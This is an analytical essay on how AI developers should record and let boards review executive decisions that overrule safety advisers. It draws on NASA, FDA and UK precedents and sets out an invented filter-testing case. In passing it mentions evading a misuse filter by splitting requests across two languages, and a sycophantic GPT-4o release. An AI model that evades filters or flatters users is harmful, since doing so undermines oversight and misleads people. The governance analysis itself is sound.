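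An executive's curt reply to a warning can be used against him even under a strict standard that doesn't count it as accepting the risk. The email shows that he knew of the warning and let the work continue, which is a good reason to hold him responsible for what followed, even if he later says that he never accepted a risk. To defend his decision as legitimate, he would have to show that he weighed the danger, and the email doesn't show that. The detail such a defence needs belongs in the formal record, and a reply only about the deadline supplies almost none of it.

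OpenAI should also have a record of the warnings, separate from the replies. In the Preparedness Framework, it promises to track and investigate potential breaches that are reported or "otherwise identified". An email to an executive should therefore count as much as a report through the official channel if it describes a possible breach. No public account shows whether anyone at OpenAI logged these emails. An employee who gets an answer about the schedule can at least write back and ask whether the executive accepts the risk. If the executive says yes, others can examine that decision. If the executive doesn't reply, the employee has good grounds to take the question to the board.

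## Three recorded decisions against expert advice outside AI

AI companies have published little about how their leaders answer objections from safety staff, so the best records of leaders overruling experts come from governments. In 2006 NASA launched a space shuttle even though its chief engineer and safety chief had voted against the flight. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a drug for muscular dystrophy that its own reviewers considered unproven. In 2015 British ministers gave £3 million to a struggling charity against the advice of the official accountable for the money. In all three cases, the records include the objectors' own words and the name of whoever overruled them.

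### NASA's launch of STS-121

In 2003, a 1.67-pound piece of foam from the external fuel tank made a hole in the left wing of the shuttle Columbia. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, destroying the shuttle and killing seven astronauts. On the next flight, in July 2005, Discovery's tank shed another large piece of foam from a wind deflector called a PAL ramp. NASA removed the PAL ramps for the following mission, STS-121. The most dangerous foam left on the tank was in the ice-frost ramps, which keep ice from forming on 34 metal brackets. Engineers had tested a new ramp design in a wind tunnel, but it did worse than the old one. In April 2006, managers decided to keep flying the old ramps, partly because an untested change could add to the uncertainty, according to NASA's August 2006 fact sheet *Ice/Frost Ramps*.

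Before each flight NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, after which senior managers signed a certificate with the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". NASA also ranked hazards by likelihood and severity, and engineers ranked the ice-frost ramps "probable/catastrophic". *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) explained that the engineers thought foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. No shuttle had flown with a system in that category before. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's manager, thought the risk too great to accept alone and passed the decision up to NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin.

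Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and that such a piece could do catastrophic damage if it came off at the worst time and place. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable. But engineers disagreed with one another, and O'Connor thought the ramps were "just barely" in the unacceptable range.

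Griffin explained his decision to reporters on 17 June, the day the review ended and two weeks before the planned launch. According to the transcript of NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), he doubted that losing a shuttle because of the ramps was "probable", since they had never caused such a loss in 114 flights. He also thought a hasty redesign might be worse than the original. Waiting would push flights to the International Space Station into the last year or two before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and he thought the resulting rush would create its own risks.

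The flight record was weaker evidence than Griffin suggested. If the ice-frost ramps had a 2.6 per cent chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, NASA would have had a 5 per cent chance of completing 114 flights without losing one that way. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the 16 flights Griffin expected to follow would be about one in three. The earlier tanks had also all carried PAL ramps. O'Connor said engineers had closely studied the effect of removing them and didn't expect it to expose the ice-frost ramps to anything unusual.

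Griffin's better argument was that the crew had a fallback, which held even if he was wrong about the foam. A foam strike during launch would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. The danger would come at re-entry, and before then the astronauts could inspect the heat shield, try to repair it, or move into the space station and wait for the shuttle Atlantis. NASA would call for a rescue within about ten days of launch and expected to launch Atlantis about 41 days after that. The station could support everyone for about 82 days, leaving about a month to spare. Griffin admitted that without these options he would have had to "think harder" and didn't know what he would have decided.

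Although the station also had Russian Soyuz capsules, the rescue was less certain than the month's margin suggested, because Atlantis would have flown with the same kind of ramps. If foam had crippled Discovery, NASA would have had new evidence that the ramps were dangerous just as it needed to use them again. O'Connor agreed that deciding whether to launch Atlantis would then be a tough call.

Neither objector appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the station. Both men crossed out the printed concurrence on the certificate and wrote their own statements. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reproduces them. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", and added that he would not appeal "for this mission" because the crew had that shelter. O'Connor also declared himself "no go" over the possible loss of the shuttle,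 but wrote that he would not appeal Griffin's "risk acceptance" and concurred with proceeding.

They also had nobody left to appeal to inside NASA. O'Connor had voted no partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at Griffin's level. Griffin instead attended the first review, heard the argument the day before the managers signed, and formally accepted the risk there.

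Outsiders learned more from the handwritten notes than from NASA's first account. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran space operations, told reporters that O'Connor and Scolese didn't disagree with the rationale for flying, which made their votes hard to understand. One journalist asked for an explanation that his next-door neighbour could follow. The notes showed what each man still opposed and why he was willing to let the flight go ahead anyway. On 19 June NASA (2006) also published a joint statement from the two men, saying they wanted the ramps redesigned first but believed the crew could return safely.

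Discovery flew in July and landed on the 17th. Space.com's *NASA: Fewer Heat Shield Dings on Shuttle Discovery* reported that inspectors counted 96 hits on its underside, compared with 152 after the previous flight. Spaceflight Now reported that the ice-frost ramps had shed very little foam. A sheet of foam next to one ramp came off, but NASA estimated that the sheet weighed less than the 0.25 pounds allowed for that area. A hazard that was "probable" over 100 flights was unlikely to destroy a shuttle on this one, so these results don't show that the objectors were wrong.

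NASA took longer to fix the ramps than it had planned. Griffin had accepted the risk for "a few" flights, and in August 2006 NASA expected to modify the tanks from STS-117 onwards. NASA's *Space Shuttle External Tank ET-128, STS-124* (2008) dates the first modified ramps to STS-120, in late 2007, and the full redesign to STS-124, in 2008. The hazard lasted for more than a year, although the objections had been about a single mission.

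NASA later gave staff a standard way to object. Its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* say that some past objections had never reached the right decision-makers, and encourage a memo recording how each dispute was resolved. Under the version described in NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), an employee can take a dissent as far as the administrator.

### The FDA's approval of eteplirsen

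Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease in which patients lack working dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen to help patients with certain mutations produce some of this protein. The FDA can grant a drug "accelerated approval" before anyone has shown that it benefits patients, if it changes a measure "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For eteplirsen, that measure was the amount of dystrophin in patients' muscles.

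Ellis Unger, who directed the FDA office overseeing the review, thought patients would need dystrophin levels of at least 10 per cent to change the course of the disease. He didn't believe the small increase from eteplirsen predicted any benefit. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted him as writing that the review team and four other FDA offices agreed that Sarepta hadn't shown the drug to be effective at the dose it studied, though one of the four had told him so only verbally. A committee of outside advisers also voted against the drug. Before that vote, an FDA official named Bastings warned that accelerated approval "cannot be used to compensate for weak or insufficient data" (RAPS, 2016).

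Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen anyway. *Exondys Approval*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that she rejected a 10 per cent minimum and said that tests clearly showed more dystrophin in some patients. Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's Consideration of Sarepta Financial Issues Raises Eyebrows* reported that she also told the FDA's appeals board that work on treatments for the disease could suffer if the FDA refused approval.

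Only the dystrophin results bear on whether eteplirsen met the standard for accelerated approval. The aim of helping a struggling field of research, even if worthy, doesn't make a small rise in dystrophin more likely to help a patient. If Woodcock had relied on that aim alone, she would have been waiving the standard. She also argued that the results met the standard, so her decision was an overrule, although an outsider can't tell how much each reason influenced her.

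Unger filed a 27-page appeal on 18 July (Unger 2016, in *Agency Scientific Dispute*). It went first to a board chaired by Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist. The board's job, according to the FDA file on the drug, was to review how the drug centre had reached its decision, including whether it had fully considered the relevant evidence. The appeal then went to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who circulated a draft decision for comment. Unger doubted that Woodcock had considered all the evidence, and Borio complained that the draft played down how little dystrophin the drug produced.

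Califf sided with Woodcock on 16 September, 60 days after Unger appealed. He said he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion. Pink Sheet reported that he also didn't want a political appointee interfering in drug approvals. That is a good reason for restraint, but it left Unger with little chance of winning on the science. The board reviewed the process and the commissioner deferred, so nobody above Woodcock reassessed whether the evidence was good enough. The appeal did require her and Califf to answer a detailed objection in writing, and readers can still compare their answers with the objection.

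Unger also objected to how closely Woodcock had followed the review. Pink Sheet's *Eteplirsen Review Timeline* counted eight briefings for her before Sarepta applied for approval and seven afterwards. According to BioPharma Dive, senior staff thought her involvement had a "chilling" effect on scientific debate. John Jenkins, the head of the Office of New Drugs, wrote to Califf that he worried about leaving her in charge of the office when he retired (Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's 'Bias' In Sarepta Case Made Jenkins Worry About Future Drug Reviews*). A leader who joins a review early can question the evidence directly, as Griffin did at NASA, but staff may start adjusting their advice to what the leader seems to want. Woodcock's staff clearly went on disagreeing with her, so any such effect was limited.

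The FDA released the internal memos when it announced the approval, so the public learned of the dispute only after it was over. A freedom-of-information request later produced emails in which Sarepta's executives complained to Woodcock about her reviewers and begged for approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often*.

Later evidence did not quickly settle whether eteplirsen works. The FDA had required Sarepta to run a new trial to confirm the benefit, but the company did not run it on time. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Peter Stein, a senior FDA official, pointed out the delay when the agency was considering golodirsen, another Sarepta drug for the disease. A late trial doesn't show that a drug fails, but it weakens the case for approving one on thin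 evidence, because the FDA relies on the later trial to catch its mistakes.

Unger seems to have been right about a different point when he disputed the claim in Califf's draft that the approval would set no new precedent. The FDA first turned golodirsen down, but Stein granted Sarepta's appeal. Unger had objected to relying on the same unvalidated measure again, this time for a drug that also raised concerns about infections and kidney damage.

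### Ministerial directions and the Kids Company grant

The most senior civil servant in a British government department, the permanent secretary, is usually also its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. A minister may spend against the accounting officer's advice but has to take responsibility in writing. The National Audit Office, the public auditor, explains in its *Investigation* (2015) that under the government's guidance, *Managing Public Money*, an accounting officer whose minister decides to proceed should request a letter of direction. Freeguard's *Firm direction* includes propriety and value for money among the grounds for objecting. The letters then go to the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise spending. At a committee hearing, the purpose of a direction was described as "to locate responsibility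 on Ministers when they override advice".

Kids Company, a children's charity based mainly in south London, received a government grant of £4.265 million in April 2015 on the understanding that it would overhaul its finances. It soon asked for another £3 million. On 26 June, Richard Heaton, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, wrote to the ministers Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock asking for a direction on value-for-money grounds. Civil Service World's *Kids Company collapse* reported that he thought the charity had not met the conditions of the April grant. According to Civil Society's *Cabinet Office ministers overruled their top civil servant* (2015), he also warned that he would report the ministers to the auditor if they went ahead.

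The ministers replied three days later in *Kids Company* (Letwin and Hancock, 2015). They noted Heaton's concerns and ordered him to make the grant, citing the "clear conditions" they would attach. Civil Service World's *Ministers at odds with top Cabinet Office official Richard Heaton* reported that the order would take effect only once the charity had agreed to detailed terms. By then the government had published both letters online, so the public could read Heaton's objection while the payment still depended on those terms.

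The conditions were a poor answer to Heaton's doubts, because stricter terms did not make the charity better able to meet them. He had already considered the conditions, and wrote that he had "limited confidence" that the charity could carry out its restructuring plans while meeting them. The ministers could have explained why they trusted the charity more than he did, or why the grant was worth the risk even if he was right.

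Kids Company closed insolvent on 5 August, 37 days after the ministers' letter. Freeguard cited a colleague's view that the charity's troubles provided "rapid vindication" of Heaton's request. That view is mostly fair, but Public Finance's *Whitehall paid millions to Kids Company despite governance concerns, NAO finds* (2015) noted that the charity failed amid allegations of sexual and physical abuse. These could have driven away donors even if it had managed its money well, so the collapse doesn't prove that Heaton was right about its management.

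The procedure looks less effective over the charity's longer history. National Audit Office investigators found that officials had raised concerns about the charity's finances at least six times between 2002 and 2015. Over the years, central government gave it at least £42 million. Heaton's request for a direction was the first by any accounting officer in that time, according to Civil Service World's *Kids Company*, and it covered about 7 per cent of the money. The investigators had to rely on the documents still available because the period went back further than departments must keep some records.

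MPs later concluded that the ministers should not have overruled Heaton. They also blamed successive permanent secretaries, who had "failed to stand up to ministers", Civil Service World reported. The procedure gives an official a powerful way to object, but only if he is willing to embarrass a minister he works with every day. Officials who voiced concerns and then paid the grants allowed ministers to say that nobody had formally objected.

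### How the procedures compare

| | STS-121 | Eteplirsen | Kids Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objector's own text | Handwritten notes on the flight certificate | A 27-page appeal | A letter to ministers |
| Trigger for disclosure | NASA briefed the press and released documents | The drug's approval, then a freedom-of-information request | The request for a direction |
| When the public learned | Two weeks before the planned launch | When the FDA announced the approval | While the grant was still conditional |
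| Route of appeal | None above Griffin within NASA | A process review board, then the commissioner | None; the auditor and MPs can examine the decision |

In each case the objectors wrote their own text, so the public didn't have to rely on a summary by the person who had overruled them. The NASA notes were only a few lines long. They recorded each man's position, but a reader who wanted to check the engineering also needed the review documents. Unger's 27-page appeal on dystrophin contained his whole argument, but few people outside the field would read it. Heaton's letter was probably the most useful to non-specialists, because it set out a practical worry that they could compare with the ministers' reply.

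Britain had the most dependable trigger for disclosure, because once Heaton asked for a direction and the ministers gave one, the letters had to go to people outside the department. NASA was open in 2006, but that seems to have depended heavily on Griffin and his colleagues, who were eager to show that the agency had changed since Columbia. A more defensive administrator might have announced the launch date without releasing the certificate.

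Disclosure is more useful before a decision takes effect than afterwards. Congress, the astronauts and outside engineers had two weeks to challenge Griffin's reasoning before the planned launch. The FDA gave the public no such chance, although it did give its own staff one, and Unger's appeal concluded before the approval took effect.

Only the FDA had a real route of appeal, and Unger lost without getting a new ruling on the science. O'Connor and Scolese arguably did better without one. Their no votes helped bring the question to Griffin, who had the power to ground the shuttle and treated the decision as his own. An objector may gain more from reaching the right person before the decision than from a right of appeal to someone inclined to defer.

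Better procedures did not consistently lead to better outcomes. Britain's procedure was quick and made named ministers responsible, but the charity collapsed within weeks. At NASA no formal appeal remained, yet the crew returned safely.

### Where a private AI developer differs

NASA, the FDA and British departments are public bodies, so legislators can question their officials and anyone can request their documents, which is how some of Woodcock's correspondence became public. A private AI developer has to disclose much less. Even the risk summaries that California requires can omit who objected and in what words. For a developer, publishing a record like NASA's would be mostly voluntary.

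The people who made these decisions also had a public mandate that a chief executive lacks. Under NASA's *NPD 8700.1E*, a later policy, the administrator is the official who consents to safety risks "on behalf of the general public". A chief executive who accepts the residual risk of a cyberattack also exposes people outside the company to it, but nobody appointed her to consent for them, and better records would not give her that authority.

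AI companies also work faster than NASA or the FDA. NASA had spent almost a year preparing for STS-121, and the eteplirsen dispute ended nearly four months after the FDA's 26 May deadline for a decision. A company with a rival about to launch will not wait that long. This is a fair objection to copying the FDA's appeal, but not to requiring a written objection and answer, which took Heaton and the ministers only three days, including a weekend.

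Harm is harder to measure in AI. NASA could weigh foam to a hundredth of a pound and set a limit for each part of the tank. The FDA could measure dystrophin, and the British grant was a sum of money. Experts disagreed about what the numbers meant, but the subject of the dispute was clear. OpenAI's staff must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk that may depend on an attack no one has yet tried. An objection to such a judgment is harder to state precisely and to check a year later.

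Griffin's best argument, that there was a fallback, may not be available to an AI developer either. A company can sometimes withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day after the sycophancy episode. But withdrawal works as a fallback only if someone notices the problem before serious harm is done. It wouldn't work for a model people have already downloaded, or for an attack that is over in an hour.

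Publishing an objection in full, like publishing a list of omitted tests, can be dangerous. A safety group's account of how testers obtained working attack code could help an attacker, whereas O'Connor's note about foam gave nobody a way to damage a shuttle.

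## What the record of an overrule must contain

NASA, the FDA and British ministers left written records detailed enough for outsiders to compare an objection with the response to it. AI developers must document much of their case for releasing a model. But neither OpenAI's frameworks nor the EU's Code of Practice clearly requires an executive to explain why she rejected her experts' advice.

### What developers already have to write down

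The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to documenting the reports that staff make to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The SAG must also give Leadership a rationale for its recommendations. OpenAI does not make a similar promise to document Leadership's response or the reasons for it. A chief executive could reject a recommendation in one word, or by launching the model without replying, and OpenAI would still have kept its documentation promises. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but those reasons need not address objections to the release.

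OpenAI's written rules require a fuller record when an engineer changes an important server than when the chief executive rejects safety advice. For High models, OpenAI calls for "comprehensive records" of changes to its systems and a way to undo them, and it wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure.

The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to requiring an answer. In it, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification "may no longer hold". OpenAI must therefore justify a release in writing even if the SAG opposed it, but the justification need not describe the SAG's opposition.

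That promise closely follows the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign the Code prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for each model it covers. Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", they justify the risks in detail, list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold", and describe how they decided to proceed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes all three elements. OpenAI's public text includes the justification and the conditions but not the description of the decision process. The omission may mean little, because OpenAI calls the document a public summary of its framework for EU purposes, and the Code requires the description anyway.

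For anyone studying an overrule, that description is the most useful part of the report. The Code requires it to cover the influence of outsiders, such as independent evaluators, but doesn't mention dissent inside the company. A developer could argue that it only has to describe its procedure. However, the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the list of outsiders is not exhaustive. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reply that nobody can understand a decision against advice without knowing what the advice was. The AI Office's reading seems better, but the text doesn't settle the question.

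The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market. The Commission's text allows redactions only where national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, including the reasons for proceeding. The public gets a summary at most. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcement, which can include requests for information and model recalls, on 2 August 2026.

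Signatories must also keep track of "key decisions" about systemic risk, which surely include overrules, and give this information to the AI Office on request. But under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, a developer need not keep the information in one place and may compile it when the office asks. The Code's ten-year retention period may not apply to key decisions, because it appears after a list of technical documents and before the passage on key decisions. For serious incidents, the Code warns that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of one. The reasons for an overrule are at least as easy to lose, since some may exist only in one person's memory.

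OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case could supply much of the evidence for a record, but it is written to support a release, so a later reader would still need to see the objection that was overruled.

### The fields and the failures they expose

A record of an overrule might be two or three pages long, plus attachments. It should start with the advice in the advisers' own words, attached in full, with the members' votes and any minority opinion. A reader can then compare the advice with the executive's account of it and see whether anyone altered or softened the advice, as a manager allegedly did with the review of Google's Bard.

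The record should also identify the evidence the advisers reviewed and the exact version of the model, so that readers can tell if the advisers reviewed the wrong one. A product name isn't enough, because a company may release several versions under the same name. Engineers can identify a file by its hash, a short string calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. They should also use hashes to identify filters and other safeguards, which a company can change without changing the model.

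The record has to state which version of the model each finding came from, because testers sometimes have good reason to use a version that customers will never see. OpenAI, for example, measures dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Those tests can show how dangerous the model might be, but measuring how well the safeguards work requires tests with them switched on.

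The record should quote the requirement at issue from the framework in force at the time, along with any numerical threshold that staff set in advance. The executive should then state whether the model meets the requirement. Her answer shows whether she is disagreeing with her experts or waiving the requirement.

The record should also name the person who made the decision and state the source of their authority. If the chief executive has designated someone else to decide, the record should include the dated designation and its limits. A head of product who accepts a risk without permission would have no designation to attach.

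The executive should answer each objection separately: accept it, reject it with evidence, or concede it and explain why she tolerates the risk. Separate answers expose objections that nobody considered. OpenAI executives reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule. Under this requirement, they would have had to address the warning itself or leave the answer blank.

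The record of an overrule should include conditions, an expiry date and triggers for reversal, because without them a temporary risk can become permanent. The conditions limit who may use the model and how. Someone must decide again by the expiry date. Each trigger needs a measurable event, a named person to act on it and a deadline. The Code's grounds for updating a Model Report are a good starting list of triggers. They include changes in a model's abilities or use, serious incidents, near misses, and better tests that cast doubt on earlier results. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but its framework doesn't name anyone to do this or set a deadline.

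The record should disclose specific conflicts of interest, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date or a planned sale of shares. Stating that the executive owns shares is not enough, because most executives do. The Code's recommended division of duties includes an executive who monitors systemic risk and doesn't run research or product development. Attaching that person's opinion to the record would give the board a view from someone with less to gain from the launch.

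Finally, the record must contain the times of the decision, the notice to the board and the launch. Reviewers can use these times to detect whether the executive wrote her reasons afterwards and whether the notice arrived too late to matter. The executive shouldn't be able to edit them. OpenAI lists an "uneditable database" of AI agents' actions as one possible safeguard against misaligned models, and a similar log would suit executives' decisions.

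### An invented overrule

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Calder is the chief executive of a developer whose new coding model has High cyber capability. The company's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. In January 2027 staff decide that, to meet this requirement, the model's filter may miss no more than 2 per cent of test requests for attack code.

On Wednesday 3 March the safety group reports that the filter missed 70 of 2,000 requests, or 3.5 per cent. Account monitoring took nine hours to flag a tester posing as a criminal, who completed a simulated attack in three hours. The group recommends delaying the 11 March launch by four weeks.

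Engineers find that 46 of the 70 misses involved one trick, splitting a request between two languages. They fix the filter, and it now misses 24 of the original requests, or 1.2 per cent. Because they used those requests to design the fix, they also write 500 new ones, and the filter misses eight, or 1.6 per cent. On Friday the group replies that 500 requests are too few and repeats its advice. On Monday 8 March Calder overrules the group and signs the following record.

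| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Delay four weeks, by five votes to one; reports of 3 and 5 March attached in full |
| Evidence and version | Model build 7.3, tested with filter 11 and then filter 12; release uses build 7.3 with filter 12; hashes attached |
| Requirement | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk; the filter may miss at most 2 per cent. Calder states that the model meets this |
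| Decider and authority | Ruth Calder, chief executive, under the framework's rule on final decisions |
| Answer on missed requests | Rejected: filter 12 missed 1.6 per cent of new requests |
| Answer on the size of the test | Accepted in part: staff will test 500 more new requests each week, about 4,000 before the approval expires |
| Answer on slow monitoring | Accepted: access only for 300 companies whose identity staff have checked. Calder tolerates the remaining risk from stolen accounts |
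| Expiry | 10 May 2027 |
| Triggers | More than 15 misses in a weekly test, a confirmed attack, or any change to the model or filter. The head of security must suspend access within four hours |
| Conflicts | Shares, and a $2 million bonus if the model launches by 31 March |
| Times | Decision 8 March, 16:10; full record sent to the board's safety committee, 16:25; launch 11 March, 09:00 |

Some entries need their own reason. Calder chose to suspend access after more than 15 misses in 500, although a limit of 2 per cent corresponds to 10. She chose the higher number because a filter that truly misses 1.6 per cent of requests would exceed 10 by chance in nearly one week out of five, but would exceed 15 in fewer than one week out of a hundred. The drawback is that a filter somewhat worse than the limit could stay in use for weeks.

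The procedure is sound, but a reader can still think the decision was wrong. Eight misses in 500 requests are consistent with a true miss rate of about 3 per cent, so Calder couldn't be confident that the filter met the limit when she launched. She planned to collect the missing evidence while customers used the model. A strict reader might say she had waived the requirement and called it a disagreement. The board's committee could raise this with her in the two and a half days before launch. It could also ask about the bonus, which she would have lost by launching on 8 April, as the group advised.

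### Changing one field at a time

Suppose that Calder writes no answers on 8 March and tells the board only that the launch will go ahead. On 17 April criminals use a stolen account to attack a hospital. Three days later she writes the answers in the table and dates them 8 March. A reader cannot tell whether she considered stolen accounts before the launch or added them once she knew what had gone wrong. The reader can't rely on the triggers either, since the head of security may never have received them. Calder may honestly remember weighing all this in March, and a note dated 20 April could still explain her thinking, but the false date makes even the true parts of the record hard to trust. Sending the full record to the board at the time guards against this, because the committee can check any later version against its own copy.

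Now suppose the record is prompt, but Calder's staff replace the group's reports with one sentence: "The safety group raised concerns about filtering and monitoring, which management has addressed." Calder did address them, so the sentence isn't quite false. But it omits that the group wanted a delay, so a reader couldn't tell whether she overruled anyone. It also omits the comparison between nine hours of monitoring and a three-hour attack. Without that comparison, the limit of 300 companies looks like extra caution, when it was Calder's answer to a serious weakness.

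A change of model can be harder to notice. On 10 March engineers replace build 7.3 with build 7.4, which runs faster, and nobody amends the record. The filter may work just as well with the new build, but a reader can't tell whether any of the tests apply to the model customers received. Comparing the hashes would reveal the substitution, but a record that gave only the product's name would appear complete. Under the Code, if a deliberate change materially undermines the developer's justification, the developer must reassess the risks and update its Model Report before releasing the changed version. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the faster build is such a change, and the record should also include that judgement.

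If Calder leaves out only the expiry date, the record is accurate on the day she signs it but becomes less useful every month. By September, attackers have had six months to invent new tricks, and the same 300 companies still have access. A reader can't tell whether Calder still considers the risk tolerable or has forgotten about it. If the record included the date, anyone could see that the model had been running without approval since 10 May.

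### Objections to written records

Company lawyers may well prefer short records, because a document in which experts predict harm and an executive accepts the risk would be very useful to anyone who sues the executive after an accident.

But warnings often survive anyway, as the emails to OpenAI's executives about monitoring did. Those executives seem to have lacked a considered answer to point to. An executive with good reasons is better off if she can prove she had them at the time, especially if she has to rely on the good-faith exception in California's SB 53. The Code also offers some reassurance. EU law requires the AI Office to protect confidential information that developers submit, and the drafters state in the Future of Life Institute's edition that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

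These protections have limits. The statement about admissions covers incident reports, not overrules, and the AI Office's duty of confidentiality wouldn't stop an American court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. An executive whose reasons were poor does increase her legal risk by writing them down. That is partly desirable, because it may make her reconsider. But it could also lead a cautious executive to follow bad advice to avoid creating a record, and the public would then lose the benefits of a safe model.

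Legal privilege creates the opposite problem. In the United States, a company can usually refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was to obtain legal advice. A company might therefore send every safety objection through its lawyers and claim that the whole record is privileged. But privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, and it is harder to claim for a document that the company needed for a business decision. The simplest solution is to keep the decision record separate from any legal memo, and to promise in the framework that the board will receive the record. Courts may still take months to resolve disputes over documents that mix legal and safety advice. These disputes don't affect the board's own access, since the privilege normally belongs to the company it directs.

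A more serious worry is that advisers will soften what they write. A member of a safety group who expects journalists to read her words one day may write "some concerns remain" and give her real opinion by telephone. The record would then be complete but misleading. Companies can make this harder by asking advisers to record whether they recommend releasing or waiting, how large they estimate the risk to be, and what result would change their minds. A specific finding such as "the filter missed 70 of 2,000 requests" is difficult to soften. Giving the full advice to the board and publishing only a summary would also help.

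Fear of the executive may matter more than fear of publicity, and a form does little to reduce it. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities. But these examples aren't firm requirements, and the second doesn't clearly protect an adviser who objects only inside the company. At OpenAI, such an adviser also depends on Leadership for reappointment. Even British officials, whose jobs were far more secure, took years to object formally to a Kids Company grant.

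A well-completed form can also make a bad decision look proper. Calder's record has a table, hashes and times to the minute, so a hurried director might approve it without noticing that the evidence on the filter was thin. Executives could also learn which phrases satisfy the board and reuse them. The best defence is to require entries that later results could prove wrong. Calder predicted, in effect, that the filter would miss no more than 2 per cent of requests, and the weekly tests would show by May whether she was right. If she had written only that the safeguards were "robust", no later result could have contradicted her.

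That defence works only if someone checks the predictions. In their July 2025 statement on the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office had too few staff, and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A company's directors have even less time, because they meet only occasionally and have other business. If a developer produced a record like Calder's for every minor disagreement, the directors would probably stop reading closely. The developer should reserve the full form for decisions against the advisory body's recommendation, and give the board a short list of the other disagreements.

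## Whether a board can review an overrule

Ruth Calder, the invented chief executive, sent the record of her overrule to the board's safety committee on a Monday afternoon and launched her model on Thursday morning. The directors could have stopped her in between, but a company has to prepare for such a review long before any particular launch. To review an overrule, a board needs:

- notice before the release
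- the objection in the advisers' own words
- directors who are able to judge it
- technical advice from people who don't answer to management
- time to ask questions and check the answers
- the power to stop a release or reverse it

Calder gave her directors notice and the full objection, but a director who doubted her evidence about the filter would have wanted more requests tested before Thursday. If only Calder's engineers could run those tests, the committee would have depended on the people whose work it was checking.

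### What OpenAI promises to tell its board

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to send each case to Leadership, with reasons and draft next steps, and to share it with the board (OpenAI, 2023). The directors did not have to ask for the group's advice, and a chief executive who rejected it would have known that they already had a copy. The second version, from April 2025, left out most of this procedure.

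| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the SAG's advice | Leadership and the board | Leadership |
| Regular reports to the board | Monthly | None promised |
| Other documents | OpenAI sends them unasked | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may require them |
| Who chooses the SAG's members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Who may reverse a decision | The board | The board |

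Both versions of the framework promise directors "visibility into processes". The 2023 version also gave them the documents, but the current one guarantees little else unless they ask. Directors could know that the SAG advises and the chief executive decides without knowing that the chief executive had rejected its advice in a particular case. They can demand a report on that decision, but they would first need a reason to suspect it had been made.

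OpenAI may tell the SSC more than the framework requires. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that the committee and the board would continue to receive regular reports on technical assessments of its models, and that the committee would have regular contact with safety and security staff. Directors could learn of a disagreement that way. But a technical assessment might include a filter's miss rate and leave out that the SAG wanted to delay the launch. OpenAI could fix this by restoring the 2023 rule, which would require the SAG's chair to send recommendations to one more recipient.

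### How the committee gained the power to stop a release

OpenAI (2024) formed the SSC in May 2024 with Sam Altman as one of the four directors leading it, so the chief executive would have helped to review his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman. Peters's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* reported that it would have authority to delay launches over safety concerns, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* confirmed that power in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI left that power out of its new Preparedness Framework, under which the SSC may review a decision but only the board may reverse it.

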